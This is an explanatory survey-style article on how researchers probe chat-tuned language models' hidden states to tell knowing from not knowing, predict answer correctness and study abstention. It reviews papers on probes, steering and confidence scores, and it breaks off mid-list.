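# Internal knowledge representations and abstention in chat-tuned language models

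## What do knowing, not knowing and abstaining mean for a chat model?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a *base model*, which can continue any passage but doesn't consistently answer questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant, or chat model, through *chat tuning*. They train it on example dialogues, on people's preferences between rival answers and often by reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts earn rewards. Models seem to learn most facts in the first stage. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained Google's PaLM 2-S further on question-and-answer pairs and found that it learned pairs containing new facts much more slowly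 than pairs containing facts it already knew.

*Abstention* is when a chat model withholds an answer to a factual question for any reason, often by saying "I don't know", and it is visible in the output. *Ignorance* is lacking the fact, which a single reply does not reveal, because a chat model sometimes declines a question it could have answered correctly and sometimes answers fluently when it learned nothing relevant in training. Researchers therefore study the numbers inside the network, mostly in open models with about 2 to 14 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). In their papers, "the model knows X" means that the model passes a stated test, so the meaning of the claim depends heavily on which test they use.

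### Four cases and two awkward ones

Two yes-or-no questions give four cases.

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **It has the fact** | Correct answer | Over-abstention |
| **It lacks the fact** | Hallucination | Warranted abstention |

A hallucination is a confident answer that is false or unsupported. Some authors, including Kazei (2026) in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, prefer "confabulation" because "hallucination" implies a false perception.

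The rows of the table are harder to fill in than the columns. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sorted replies from Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat into a similar grid. They counted the model as having a fact only if it answered the question correctly in all ten of ten sampled replies. Suppose it answers correctly in seven of ten and then, on a further try, says that it does not know. That reply is a warranted abstention under their rule, but it would be an over-abstention if the threshold were five out of ten. Any published rate of over-abstention depends on a threshold of this sort.

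The table also doesn't classify two cases well. One is the lucky guess, a correct answer from a model that lacks the fact. A model that always answered "Paris" when asked for the birthplace of someone with a French name would be right fairly often. Experimenters can reduce the problem by choosing questions that are hard to guess. For this reason, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used only questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

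A model can also give a wrong answer to something it knows. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for such errors on 4,000 questions from PopQA, which includes many little-known people and works. For each question they took one *greedy* answer, generated by choosing the most probable token at every step, and five *sampled* answers, generated by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the greedy answer was wrong but at least one sampled answer was right, they called this a knowledge-available error. They found 71 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 33 in Qwen3.5-9B and 35 in Gemma-3-12B-it.

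Those counts are probably too low. A right answer that comes up on 5% of draws will be missing from all five samples 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). The method can also err the other way, since one correct answer in five draws may be luck. Sadeghi and Becker therefore say that their labels describe whether this sampling procedure can reach a correct answer, not what the model knows. They divide the errors with no correct answer in reach by how often the error recurs. An *uncertain error* recurs in at most two of the five samples, and a *confident error* in at least four. They also split abstentions by whether a correct answer turned up among the six responses.

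### Three tests of knowing

The simplest test of whether a model knows a fact is to ask once and grade the greedy answer. Most question-answering benchmarks do this, and it works well enough for comparing whole models. It is a weak test of whether one model knows a particular fact, because rephrasing the question can change the answer. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models (2024)*, a survey, uses the term "prompt-sensitive known knowledge" for facts that a model gives under some phrasings but not others. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable whole answer, because it picks the most probable token at each step, and the most probable first token does not always begin that answer.

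A more reliable test is to sample many answers and check whether most are right. The best-known version is SliCK, from the 2024 paper by Gekhman and colleagues. They put each question to PaLM 2-S under ten different prompts, each with four worked examples, and collected one greedy and sixteen sampled answers per prompt. A fact is *HighlyKnown* if every greedy answer is right, *MaybeKnown* if only some are, *WeaklyKnown* if only sampled answers are right, and *Unknown* if no answer is. For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model correctly answered Punta Gorda under some prompts but answered Belmopan under others, so the fact is MaybeKnown. Across their question set, 24% of facts were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) still sorts its facts by the same four levels.

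SliCK counts a fact as known, though only weakly, if the model produces it even once in 170 attempts, while Cheng and colleagues counted it as known only if the model answered correctly every time. Requiring most samples to be correct falls between the two, and can give a different result from the greedy test even when the phrasing and prompt stay the same. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 30% and the rest is spread over many wrong answers, the greedy answer may well be right even though about seven in ten samples are wrong.

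In the third test, the experimenter supplies a list of candidate answers, so the model does not have to produce one. The experimenter runs the model on the question together with each candidate and computes a score from the network's internal state. The model passes if the right answer scores highest. Gekhman and colleagues computed the score with a small classifier, which they trained on other questions so that it could not learn the fact being tested.

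In one example of how far the tests can diverge, they asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
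| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

The model puts 76% of the probability on "BMW", so the greedy answer and most of the samples are wrong. A SliCK-style test would still find some knowledge, since "Volvo", which the graders accepted, should appear about once in eighty draws. The other correct answer, "Volvo Buses", did not appear in 1,000 draws. The internal score, however, ranks these two answers first and second. The authors call this kind of gap between internal scores and output hidden knowledge.

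Treating the internal test as the true one and the others as approximations to it would be rash. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first but scored it only 0.465, which means it rated the answer slightly more likely wrong than right. The result also depends on the list of candidates, since every method would have produced the same ranking if the only candidates had been "Volvo" and "BMW engines". Both correct answers also repeat a word from the question, and one example cannot rule out that the classifier picked up on this cue without any knowledge of buses. The tests measure different things: what a user will see, what repeated asking can recover, and what an outside observer can extract from the network. Anyone claiming that a model "knows" something therefore needs to name the test used.

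### Why a model withholds an answer

Lack of knowledge is only one reason to abstain. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, distinguish three: the question is unclear or has no answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of questions that differ only in the part that gives the reason:

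- *Unclear question.* "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous, because more than one film has that title. Adding "2006" settles it.
- *Limit of knowledge.* The model should be able to say who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. It should abstain on *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist.
- *Conflict with values.* A request for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan becomes a request for one on picking the lock of a front door.

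*Knowledge-based abstention* is declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as people do when they say "I don't know." A *safety refusal* is declining because an answer would do harm or break a policy. The wording of a reply doesn't always distinguish the two, since a model can say "I can't help with that" in either case.

Wen and colleagues also express their scheme as a formula, which gives each exchange three scores between 0 and 1 for whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the question and response fit human values. The system should abstain completely if any score is 0 and answer if all three are 1. Otherwise it should abstain partially, for example by declining and then offering a guess. The formula specifies how a system should behave, but leaves open whether a trained network computes three separate quantities, only one, or nothing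 similar.

Measuring abstention takes at least two numbers. Itai and colleagues report the abstention rate, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. A model that says "I don't know" to everything scores 100% on both. Studies also differ in how they decide when a model should abstain. Itai and colleagues give each question a label that is the same for every model, whereas Cheng and colleagues base the label on the tested model's own record of answers.

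### What nobody knows and what this model does not know

The labels differ because the questions are of different kinds. The knowledge-boundary survey separates *model-agnostic* unknowns, which no person or model can answer, from *model-specific* unknowns, which people can answer but a given model cannot. Whether there will be a war in 2090 is a model-agnostic unknown, while the capital of Toledo District may be a model-specific one.

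Many experiments study a model's limits with unanswerable questions, because the experimenter can be certain that the model does not have the answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses open questions with no definitive answer, reading passages that do not contain what the question asks for, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Similarly, Itai and colleagues classify a question about who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie* under limits of knowledge, although no human reader could answer it either.

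The substitution is risky because unanswerable questions often have recognisable surface features, such as a mention of the distant future or a name that resembles nothing in the training data, and a model may abstain in response to those features. Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 784 questions. These included 153 on obscure facts that were public before the model's training data ended, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars (Rod Steiger), and 488 on events after the data ended. The model failed on about two thirds of the obscure questions and never abstained on them. All 147 of its abstentions were on the questions about later events, nearly all of which mention a year. Someone who tested only the later events might conclude that missing knowledge makes this model abstain, but the recent dates in the questions would also explain the abstentions.

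### Hidden states and how to read them

Each token of the text has a *hidden state*, a vector of numbers, at every layer of the network. In Qwen3-1.7B, each token has 29 hidden states of 2,048 entries, one before the first layer and one after each of the 28 layers. The first encodes the token itself. Each layer then computes updates from the current state and adds them to it, using two kinds of component: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks (also called MLPs), which transform the state at a single position. The running total is called the *residual stream*. Because it is a sum, researchers can separate it into the contributions of individual components. Nguyen and colleagues do this to estimate how much each component pushes the model towards answering or abstaining.

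Most of the experiments examine the model's state at the last token of the prompt. By then the model has processed the whole question but has not started its reply, so nothing in the state can come from the reply.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. Kazei takes the hidden states for a set of labelled questions, puts their entries on a common scale, compresses each vector to 16 numbers and fits a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no prediction. He trains on four fifths of the questions, tests on the rest, and repeats this until every question has been tested once. A linear probe like this one corresponds to a *direction* in the space of hidden states, and it scores each state by its position along that direction. Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly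 chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

Probing requires the researcher to name the property in advance, but a *sparse autoencoder* does not. This second network is trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. People then read the texts on which each direction, or *feature*, is active and try to work out what it represents. Kazei broke down the direction associated with refusals in Qwen3-1.7B into such features and found ones for apology, hedging, official language and the stock openings of refusals.

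### A direction from two averages

The most common way to find a direction, which requires no training, is to average the hidden states for each of two groups of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Itai and colleagues build their abstention directions this way, using 64 pairs of questions for each reason to abstain.

Suppose a model's states have only two entries. The mean state is (3, 1) over questions with familiar names and (1, 3) over questions with unfamiliar names. Subtracting the familiar mean from the unfamiliar mean gives (−2, 2), a vector of length 2.83. Dividing by that length gives the unit direction (−0.71, 0.71). A state's *projection* is its position along this direction, found by multiplying each entry of the state by the matching entry of the direction and adding the results. The projection is −1.41 for the familiar mean and +1.41 for the unfamiliar mean, with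 zero halfway between. A probe that uses this direction classifies any state with a positive projection as unfamiliar.

*Steering* uses the same direction to change the state while the model runs. Adding twice the unit direction to (3, 1) gives (1.59, 2.41), and the projection moves from −1.41 to 0.59. The state now lies on the unfamiliar side of the midpoint, although the name in the question hasn't changed. If the model starts to say "I don't know", the direction affects its behaviour.

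*Ablation* removes the direction instead. Subtracting each state's component along the line turns both (3, 1) and (1, 3) into (2, 2), so later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish the two averages. If abstention on unfamiliar names then disappears, the behaviour depended on the direction. Researchers also ablate whole components, for example by switching off an attention head.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden state. Only an intervention, by steering or ablation, can show that the model uses that information, because the later layers may not use a pattern that a classifier finds easily. Interventions also need controls, since a large enough change in any direction will disturb the output. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at strengths that alter the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, and include random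 directions when they steer the model towards abstention.

The best direction for detecting a property may also differ from the best one for changing it. In the toy model, suppose the states within each group have a variance of 4 along the first entry and 1 along the second. The first entry is then noisier, so a good classifier gives it less weight. Dividing each entry of the difference of the means, (−2, 2), by its variance gives (−0.5, 2), or (−0.24, 0.97) at unit length, which is about 31 degrees away from the original direction. The new direction separates the groups better, but shifting one group's mean to the other's still requires moving along (−2, 2).

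In real models, a direction that detects a property well can steer it much less effectively than the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. The best probe directions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but steering with them had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the difference in means, so the gap depends on the property and has to be measured each time.

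## Can hidden states show whether a model will answer correctly?

Hidden states can predict whether a model will answer a short factual question correctly, though far from perfectly. A probe on the last hidden state before the reply usually ranks the questions a model will get right above those it will get wrong. Most published AUROCs fall between about 0.6 and 0.9. The AUROC depends on the model, the questions and what the researchers count as a right answer, and it tends to drop when the model has to work through a problem in steps.

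### Training a model to predict its own success

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large experiment at Anthropic. The researchers trained base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. To make training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and ten times labelled "I don't know". They added a small output layer that converts the hidden state at the last token into a probability, and trained it together with the rest of the network.

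On trivia questions held back from training, P(IK) from the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864, where a question counted as known if more than half of its sampled answers were right. The scores were also well calibrated, so on questions scored at 70%, about 70% of the sampled answers were right. Training on trivia alone gave uneven results on other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on GSM8K (a set of school word problems), and 0.606 on completing passages from stories. Adding every task except GSM8K to the training data raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752.

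P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, it gave 78%, although the training had included no such articles.

Kadavath and colleagues noted that a model could achieve a high AUROC by learning only which questions are hard for every model. To test this, they took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data, and looked at trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 0.463 to the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 to the 826 that only B got right. Model B averaged 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but only by about six percentage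 points.

In a second check, model B learned to predict which questions model A answered correctly as well as A did (an AUROC of 0.863 for both). B did slightly better than A at predicting which questions B answered correctly (0.872 against 0.846). Much of P(IK) therefore seems to reflect how hard a question is for models in general, with a smaller part specific to the model.

### Answerability in models that answered anyway

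Because Anthropic's researchers retrained the whole network, their result doesn't show how much of the information was there beforehand. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, did not change the weights. They tested the instruction-tuned models Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion). They gave each model passages with a question about each one, and some passages did not contain the answer.

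The models usually answered the unanswerable questions anyway. The researchers scored how well they flagged these questions using F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that are flagged. A perfect score is 100. On questions from Google searches, Flan-T5 scored 5.7, while a logistic regression on its last-layer hidden state at the first generated token, trained on 800 examples, scored 86.1. Across all three models and three datasets, these classifiers scored between 75 and 91. Classifiers trained the same way on the input layer, which encodes tokens without their context, all scored below 50.

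Telling Flan-T5 in the prompt what to reply when a question has no answer raised its own F1 from 5.7 to 85.6, about the same as the classifier's. The output also depended partly on the answerability information in the hidden states. When Slobodkin and colleagues erased the answerability direction from Flan-UL2 on one of the datasets, its F1 for spotting unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2.

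However, these models encoded a relation between a question and a passage supplied with it. Detecting that a paragraph about a bridge omits its length is a different task from detecting that the model hasn't memorized the length. Later researchers also used frozen weights and a simple classifier, but returned to facts that the model has to recall without a passage.

### The usual procedure

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of the method, using six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

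1. *Ask.* They put about 60,000 TriviaQA questions to each model, with three worked examples in the prompt, and take the greedy answer.
2. *Grade.* They compare each answer with the reference and mark it right or wrong.
3. *Save.* They record the hidden state at the last token of the question, at every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones.
4. *Choose a layer.* On 10,000 questions set aside for this step, they fit a direction at each layer and keep the layer that separates right from wrong best.
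5. *Fit.* On further questions they fit a difference-in-means direction, from the average state before wrong answers to the average state before right ones. A new state's score is its projection along this direction, measured from the midpoint.
6. *Test.* They compute the AUROC on questions that played no part in the fitting, including questions from other datasets.

Many researchers fit a logistic regression in step 5 instead. Test questions must not leak into any earlier step, so Kazei fits even the rescaling and compression of the hidden states on the training questions alone.

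What a probe can show depends on the token chosen in step 3. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes detection before the answer exists from detection after the model has processed it. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) is a study of the second kind. It gave Llama-2 models a question followed by either a true or a false answer. For a question about swallowing watermelon seeds, the true answer was "Nothing happens" and the false one was that a plant grows in the stomach. The true answer moved the final hidden state further from its position at the end of the question than the false answer did. This difference appeared in the 7-billion-parameter base and chat models and in the 13-billion base model. It reflects how a model processes an answer it is given, and doesn't show that the model would have produced the right one.

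Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their scores with those of a classifier that did not use the model's hidden states. It was trained on the same right-or-wrong labels, but its input was a numerical summary of the question text from a separate OpenAI system. This classifier did slightly better on TriviaQA itself, so on familiar kinds of question the text alone predicts success about as well as the hidden state does.

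The hidden state predicted correctness better than the alternatives on most new kinds of question. Without retraining, the direction found on trivia questions beat the best alternative's AUROC by 0.05 to 0.18 on naming a city's country, 0.10 to 0.22 on the birth years of notable people, 0.04 to 0.15 on Olympic gold medals and 0.28 to 0.39 on sums such as 5 plus 2. No method predicted success well on GSM8K. Training on 160 questions gave a robust estimate of the direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set. The signal was strongest in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

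Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know" when the prompt hadn't suggested it, and these replies correlated strongly with the question's score. This is consistent with the direction representing a kind of confidence, but a correlation can't show that the direction causes the replies.

The label in step 2 also affects what a probe detects. Sadeghi and Becker trained their probe on whether any of six responses was correct, and they note that such a probe can't show whether the model recognises its own answer as false.

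### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) looks for a signal in hidden states about individual facts, not just familiar names. A model may have seen a film's title thousands of times without retaining who directed it, so hidden states that registered only familiarity would be of little help with such questions. For 1,865 of the 3,669 people, places and works in the paper's data, about half, Google's Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one fact but failed on at least one other. An unseen name is at least an unusual string of tokens, but nothing comparable in the text shows that the model has forgotten a fact about a well-known name. A probe can therefore succeed only if the hidden state combines the name with the relation in question.

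The dataset began with facts from Wikidata, an open database, about 1,000 each of football players, films, cities and songs. A template turned each fact into an unfinished statement, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". Some templates and relations revealed the label through their phrasing, so the final version drops these and keeps four relations for each type of subject.

The researchers checked where the model ranked each token of the correct answer among all the tokens in its vocabulary, instead of grading generated text. They counted a fact as *known* if more of its answer's tokens fell in the top 500 than in the bottom 30%, and as *forgotten* if the reverse held. For Gemma 2 2B, this gave 7,380 known and 7,268 forgotten facts. They then trained a linear probe at each layer on the hidden state at the last token of the statement, using 70% of the facts for training and the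 other 30% for testing.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.896 | 0.820 | 0.509 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.903 | 0.829 | 0.564 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.551 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.803 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.746 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.674 |

Pythia is a family of research models of different sizes trained on the same data. All six models in the table are base models, so this kind of signal can exist before chat tuning.

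The labels make these numbers look better than they would under a stricter test. A model that ranks "Christopher" 300th will practically never name Christopher Nolan, yet that token counts towards "known". The labels also exclude facts whose tokens mostly fall between the two bands, which removes many borderline cases. An AUROC of 0.90 here means that the hidden state separates facts the model ranks fairly high from facts it ranks very low, which is probably easier than predicting whether the greedy answer will be right.

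In Gemma 2 2B, the probe's accuracy rose steeply over the first layers, levelled off at about 0.82 around the fifth, and fell slightly in the last three. In Pythia 12B, it rose more slowly. Sparse autoencoder features for Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern, with the features for known facts separating best between about layers 6 and 14.

Tamoyan and colleagues report that in the Pythia family the gain over the baseline grows with size, from nothing at 70 million parameters to 12 points at 12 billion. Much of that growth comes from the mix of labels. The smallest model has forgotten 82% of the facts, so always guessing "forgotten" is right that often, while larger models know more and so leave more room for improvement. AUROC, which does not depend on this balance, jumps between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and then stays flat. This suggests that the signal requires a minimum model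 size rather than growing steadily with size, which is also how Tamoyan and colleagues summarize their evidence. In saved checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, the signal was absent before training, appeared early and soon levelled off.

To test robustness, they kept the probes trained on Gemma 2 2B's plain statements and changed the test statements.

| Change to the test statement | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
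| None | 0.820 | 0.896 |
| Single quotation marks round the name | 0.802 | 0.882 |
| Double quotation marks round the name | 0.797 | 0.877 |
| An unrelated sentence first | 0.791 | 0.871 |
| The same fact asked as a question first | 0.756 | 0.856 |
| Facts about other names first | 0.753 | 0.845 |
| Other facts about the same name first | 0.650 | 0.771 |

Punctuation and irrelevant text hardly matter. The largest drop comes from adding other facts about the same name, which is a problem in practice because real conversations often stay on one subject for several questions.

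### A score that needs no training

All of these probes need thousands or at least hundreds of graded answers. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, avoid this with a score called *Internal Confidence*. They put the question inside a prompt that tells the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" on whether it can answer accurately. The model never replies. They take the hidden state h at the last token and compute the probability of "Yes" as if those two words were the only options:

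P(YES) = σ((w_yes − w_no)·h)

Here w_yes and w_no are the vectors the model uses to compute scores for "yes" and "no" from a final hidden state, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The calculation is effectively a linear probe. Its direction, w_yes − w_no, comes from the model's own vocabulary vectors, so it doesn't need to be fitted.

The most informative hidden state is sometimes at an earlier layer or token than the last. On GSM8K, the best single state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was at layer 27 and an earlier token. Internal Confidence therefore computes P(YES) at every layer and over the final tokens of the prompt, then averages the results, giving less weight to those farther from the last layer and last token. A layer d steps from the last gets a weight proportional to exp(−αd²). With α set to 1, as in the experiments, the published formula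 gives the last layer 72% of the weight, the layer before it 27% and all the others together about 1%. The same rule applies across tokens, so nearly all the weight goes to four hidden states, those of the last two tokens at the last two layers.

The main comparison covered Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and used the correctness of the greedy answer as the label. Averaged over trivia, science questions and GSM8K, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.598 for Phi, 0.642 for Llama and 0.671 for Qwen. Several rival scores measure how improbable the question's text is under the model, for instance by its perplexity, and none averaged above 0.60. But a single P(YES) matched the average of the weighted Internal Confidence score for Phi, and was marginally better on science questions for both Phi and Llama.

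Chen and colleagues also compared it, on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with methods that first generate one or more answers and then measure uncertainty in them.

| Questions | Single P(YES) | Internal Confidence | Best answer-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.678 | 0.719 (0.2 s) | 0.781 (12.4 s) |
| SciQ (science) | 0.600 | 0.626 (0.2 s) | 0.715 (12.9 s) |
| GSM8K | 0.550 | 0.668 (0.3 s) | 0.685 (25.1 s) |

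The times are per question. Internal Confidence is the less accurate method in every row, but it is faster. A system can use it to decide whether to look something up, or to pass a question to a larger model, before generating an answer.

The score is also not reliably calibrated. For Phi, its average calibration error was 12.7 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for a single P(YES). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the most informative layer was much earlier in the network. The researchers used 100 labelled examples to find it, so the method was no longer training-free on that dataset.

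### Models that reason before answering

In several of these studies, hidden states predict correctness poorly on GSM8K. The number of steps in each problem seems a likely explanation. When a model recalls a birth year, most of the relevant computation has happened by the end of the prompt, whereas the result of a written-out solution also depends on tokens the model hasn't generated yet. Numbers themselves can't be the difficulty, because the trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues worked well on simple sums.

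Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested this more directly with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. They trained probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt to predict whether the majority answer from five attempts at a math problem would be correct.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe (AUROC) | Small neural network (AUROC) |
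|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

As the model reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, but the linear probe predicted its successes less well. A small neural network recovered most of the loss at high reasoning effort, which suggests that some of the information was still present in a less accessible form. This recovery isn't dependable, though, because the network did much worse than the linear probe at high effort when predicting the share of successful attempts on problems from a school mathematics contest, with a rank correlation of 0.11 against 0.40.

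The contest problems also came with difficulty ratings based on real students' results, which Lugoloobi and colleagues compared with difficulty for the models. Across GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen mathematics models, linear probes on the hidden states predicted the human ratings more accurately than they predicted the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for the ratings and 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rate. The two kinds of difficulty are still different signals, since the probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own record predicted its failures better than the human ratings did at every level of effort.

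Hidden states predict correctness better in programming than one might expect from the mathematics figures. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an experiment that used the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests. The AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for predictions from prompt length.

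Researchers can also probe the hidden states after the model has begun reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for models that pass each token through the same layers several times. In the 412 cases where the model hadn't yet stated an answer, a probe on the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. This estimate is rough because only 45 of those cases ended in a wrong answer.

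### Internal, token-level and stated confidence

Researchers had other ways to measure a model's confidence before they turned to hidden states. The most direct is the probability the model assigns to an answer. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of each token's probability given the question and the preceding tokens. Gekhman and colleagues write it as P(a | q) = ∏ P(aᵢ | q, a₍<ᵢ₎), where q is the question and a is the answer.

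The product of the token probabilities applies to only one wording of an answer. If a model puts 45% on "NYC" and 45% on "New York City", each answer looks doubtful on its own, although the model puts 90% on the same city. A wrong answer can also get a high probability, as when Gemma 2 9B put 76% on "BMW" as the maker of a Volvo bus. A probe on the question avoids the wording problem because it scores the question rather than any single answer.

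Hidden states and output scores are still related. Kazei points out that a single linear step turns the last-layer state at the end of the prompt into the scores for the first answer token. A probe on that state may therefore only detect whether one first token scores well above the others. A fair test compares the probe with a score computed from the outputs alone, as Sadeghi and Becker do for theirs.

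Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80%". It is the only one of these signals that an ordinary user can obtain, and the model generates it the same way it generates any other text. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked their models for a percentage before each question, and the probe predicted success better than those percentages did.

Some scores, such as P(True), fall between these types. Kadavath and colleagues show a model one of its own answers, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability the model assigns to "True" instead of letting it reply. Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability stayed close to 50% for typical answers. The scores improved when the prompt included such examples. On short-answer tasks, they also improved when the prompt listed several other sampled answers for comparison.

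| Signal | What it scores | Needs an answer first? | Needs graded examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last prompt token | The question | No | Yes |
| Internal Confidence | The question | No | No |
| Token probability | One wording of an answer | Yes | No |
| P(True) | A proposed answer | Yes | No, but examples help |
| Stated confidence | Whatever the prompt asks about | No | No |

Probes can detect errors that confidence scores miss, possibly because the model has information it doesn't express. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) takes its title from this idea. Its experiments plant a wrong intermediate answer in a two-step question and train probes on the hidden states of five frozen models.

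The last column of the table is a reason for caution when comparing probes with a model's stated confidence. A probe is trained on many graded answers from the model, while the model usually gets no such feedback before it states a percentage. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (2024) narrows this difference by using labelled questions to set the cut-off for both numerical confidence scores and the percentages the model states. But a cut-off is only one number, while a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights to fit. To show that a model withholds information, an experiment would have to train the model's stated confidence on the same labels as the probe and find that the probe still predicts correctness better.

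## Do those signals track truth, recall or the wording of the question?

A probe may predict a model's successes largely by detecting which questions are hard for every model, as the comparison by Kadavath and colleagues suggested. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) distinguish *question-side* information in the hidden state, such as the question's subject and format, which is the same for every model, from *model-side* information, which is specific to one model, such as whether it stored the fact. They count a prediction as self-awareness only to the extent that it uses model-side information.

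Researchers have raised three objections to the claim that probes detect a model's self-knowledge. Probes may pick up the wording of the question. They may detect that the model is recalling something, whether or not what it recalls is true. They may also fail on material unlike their training data.

### Cues in the question

Seo and colleagues describe several shortcuts in popular question sets that can help a classifier predict whether a model's answer will be marked correct. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B's answers tended to be mostly right or mostly wrong within each domain, so a classifier that recognised the domain could often predict the result. The question format also helps, because guessing succeeds half the time when a question offers two options and almost never when it is open. Faulty answer keys can create another shortcut. If the key lists only physics as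 Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as an error, and a probe can learn that answers to this type of question are often marked wrong.

Kazei tested how much such cues explain. His dataset, ConfabQA, has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts, and the rest are about the obscure facts and later events described earlier. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the questions on well-known facts, but only about 20% of those on later events.

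The obscure questions help distinguish whether a probe detects that the model will answer correctly or only that the question is about the past. If a test contains only easy older facts and recent events, these two labels are almost the same, and a probe can score well by detecting a year such as 2025. In ConfabQA, surface features of the text were enough to identify the later questions with 95% accuracy. Obscure questions are about older facts that the model still mostly gets wrong, so the two labels usually differ on them.

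Other cues remain, so Kazei also trained four classifiers that have no access to the hidden state. Their inputs are:

- the words and word pairs in the question;
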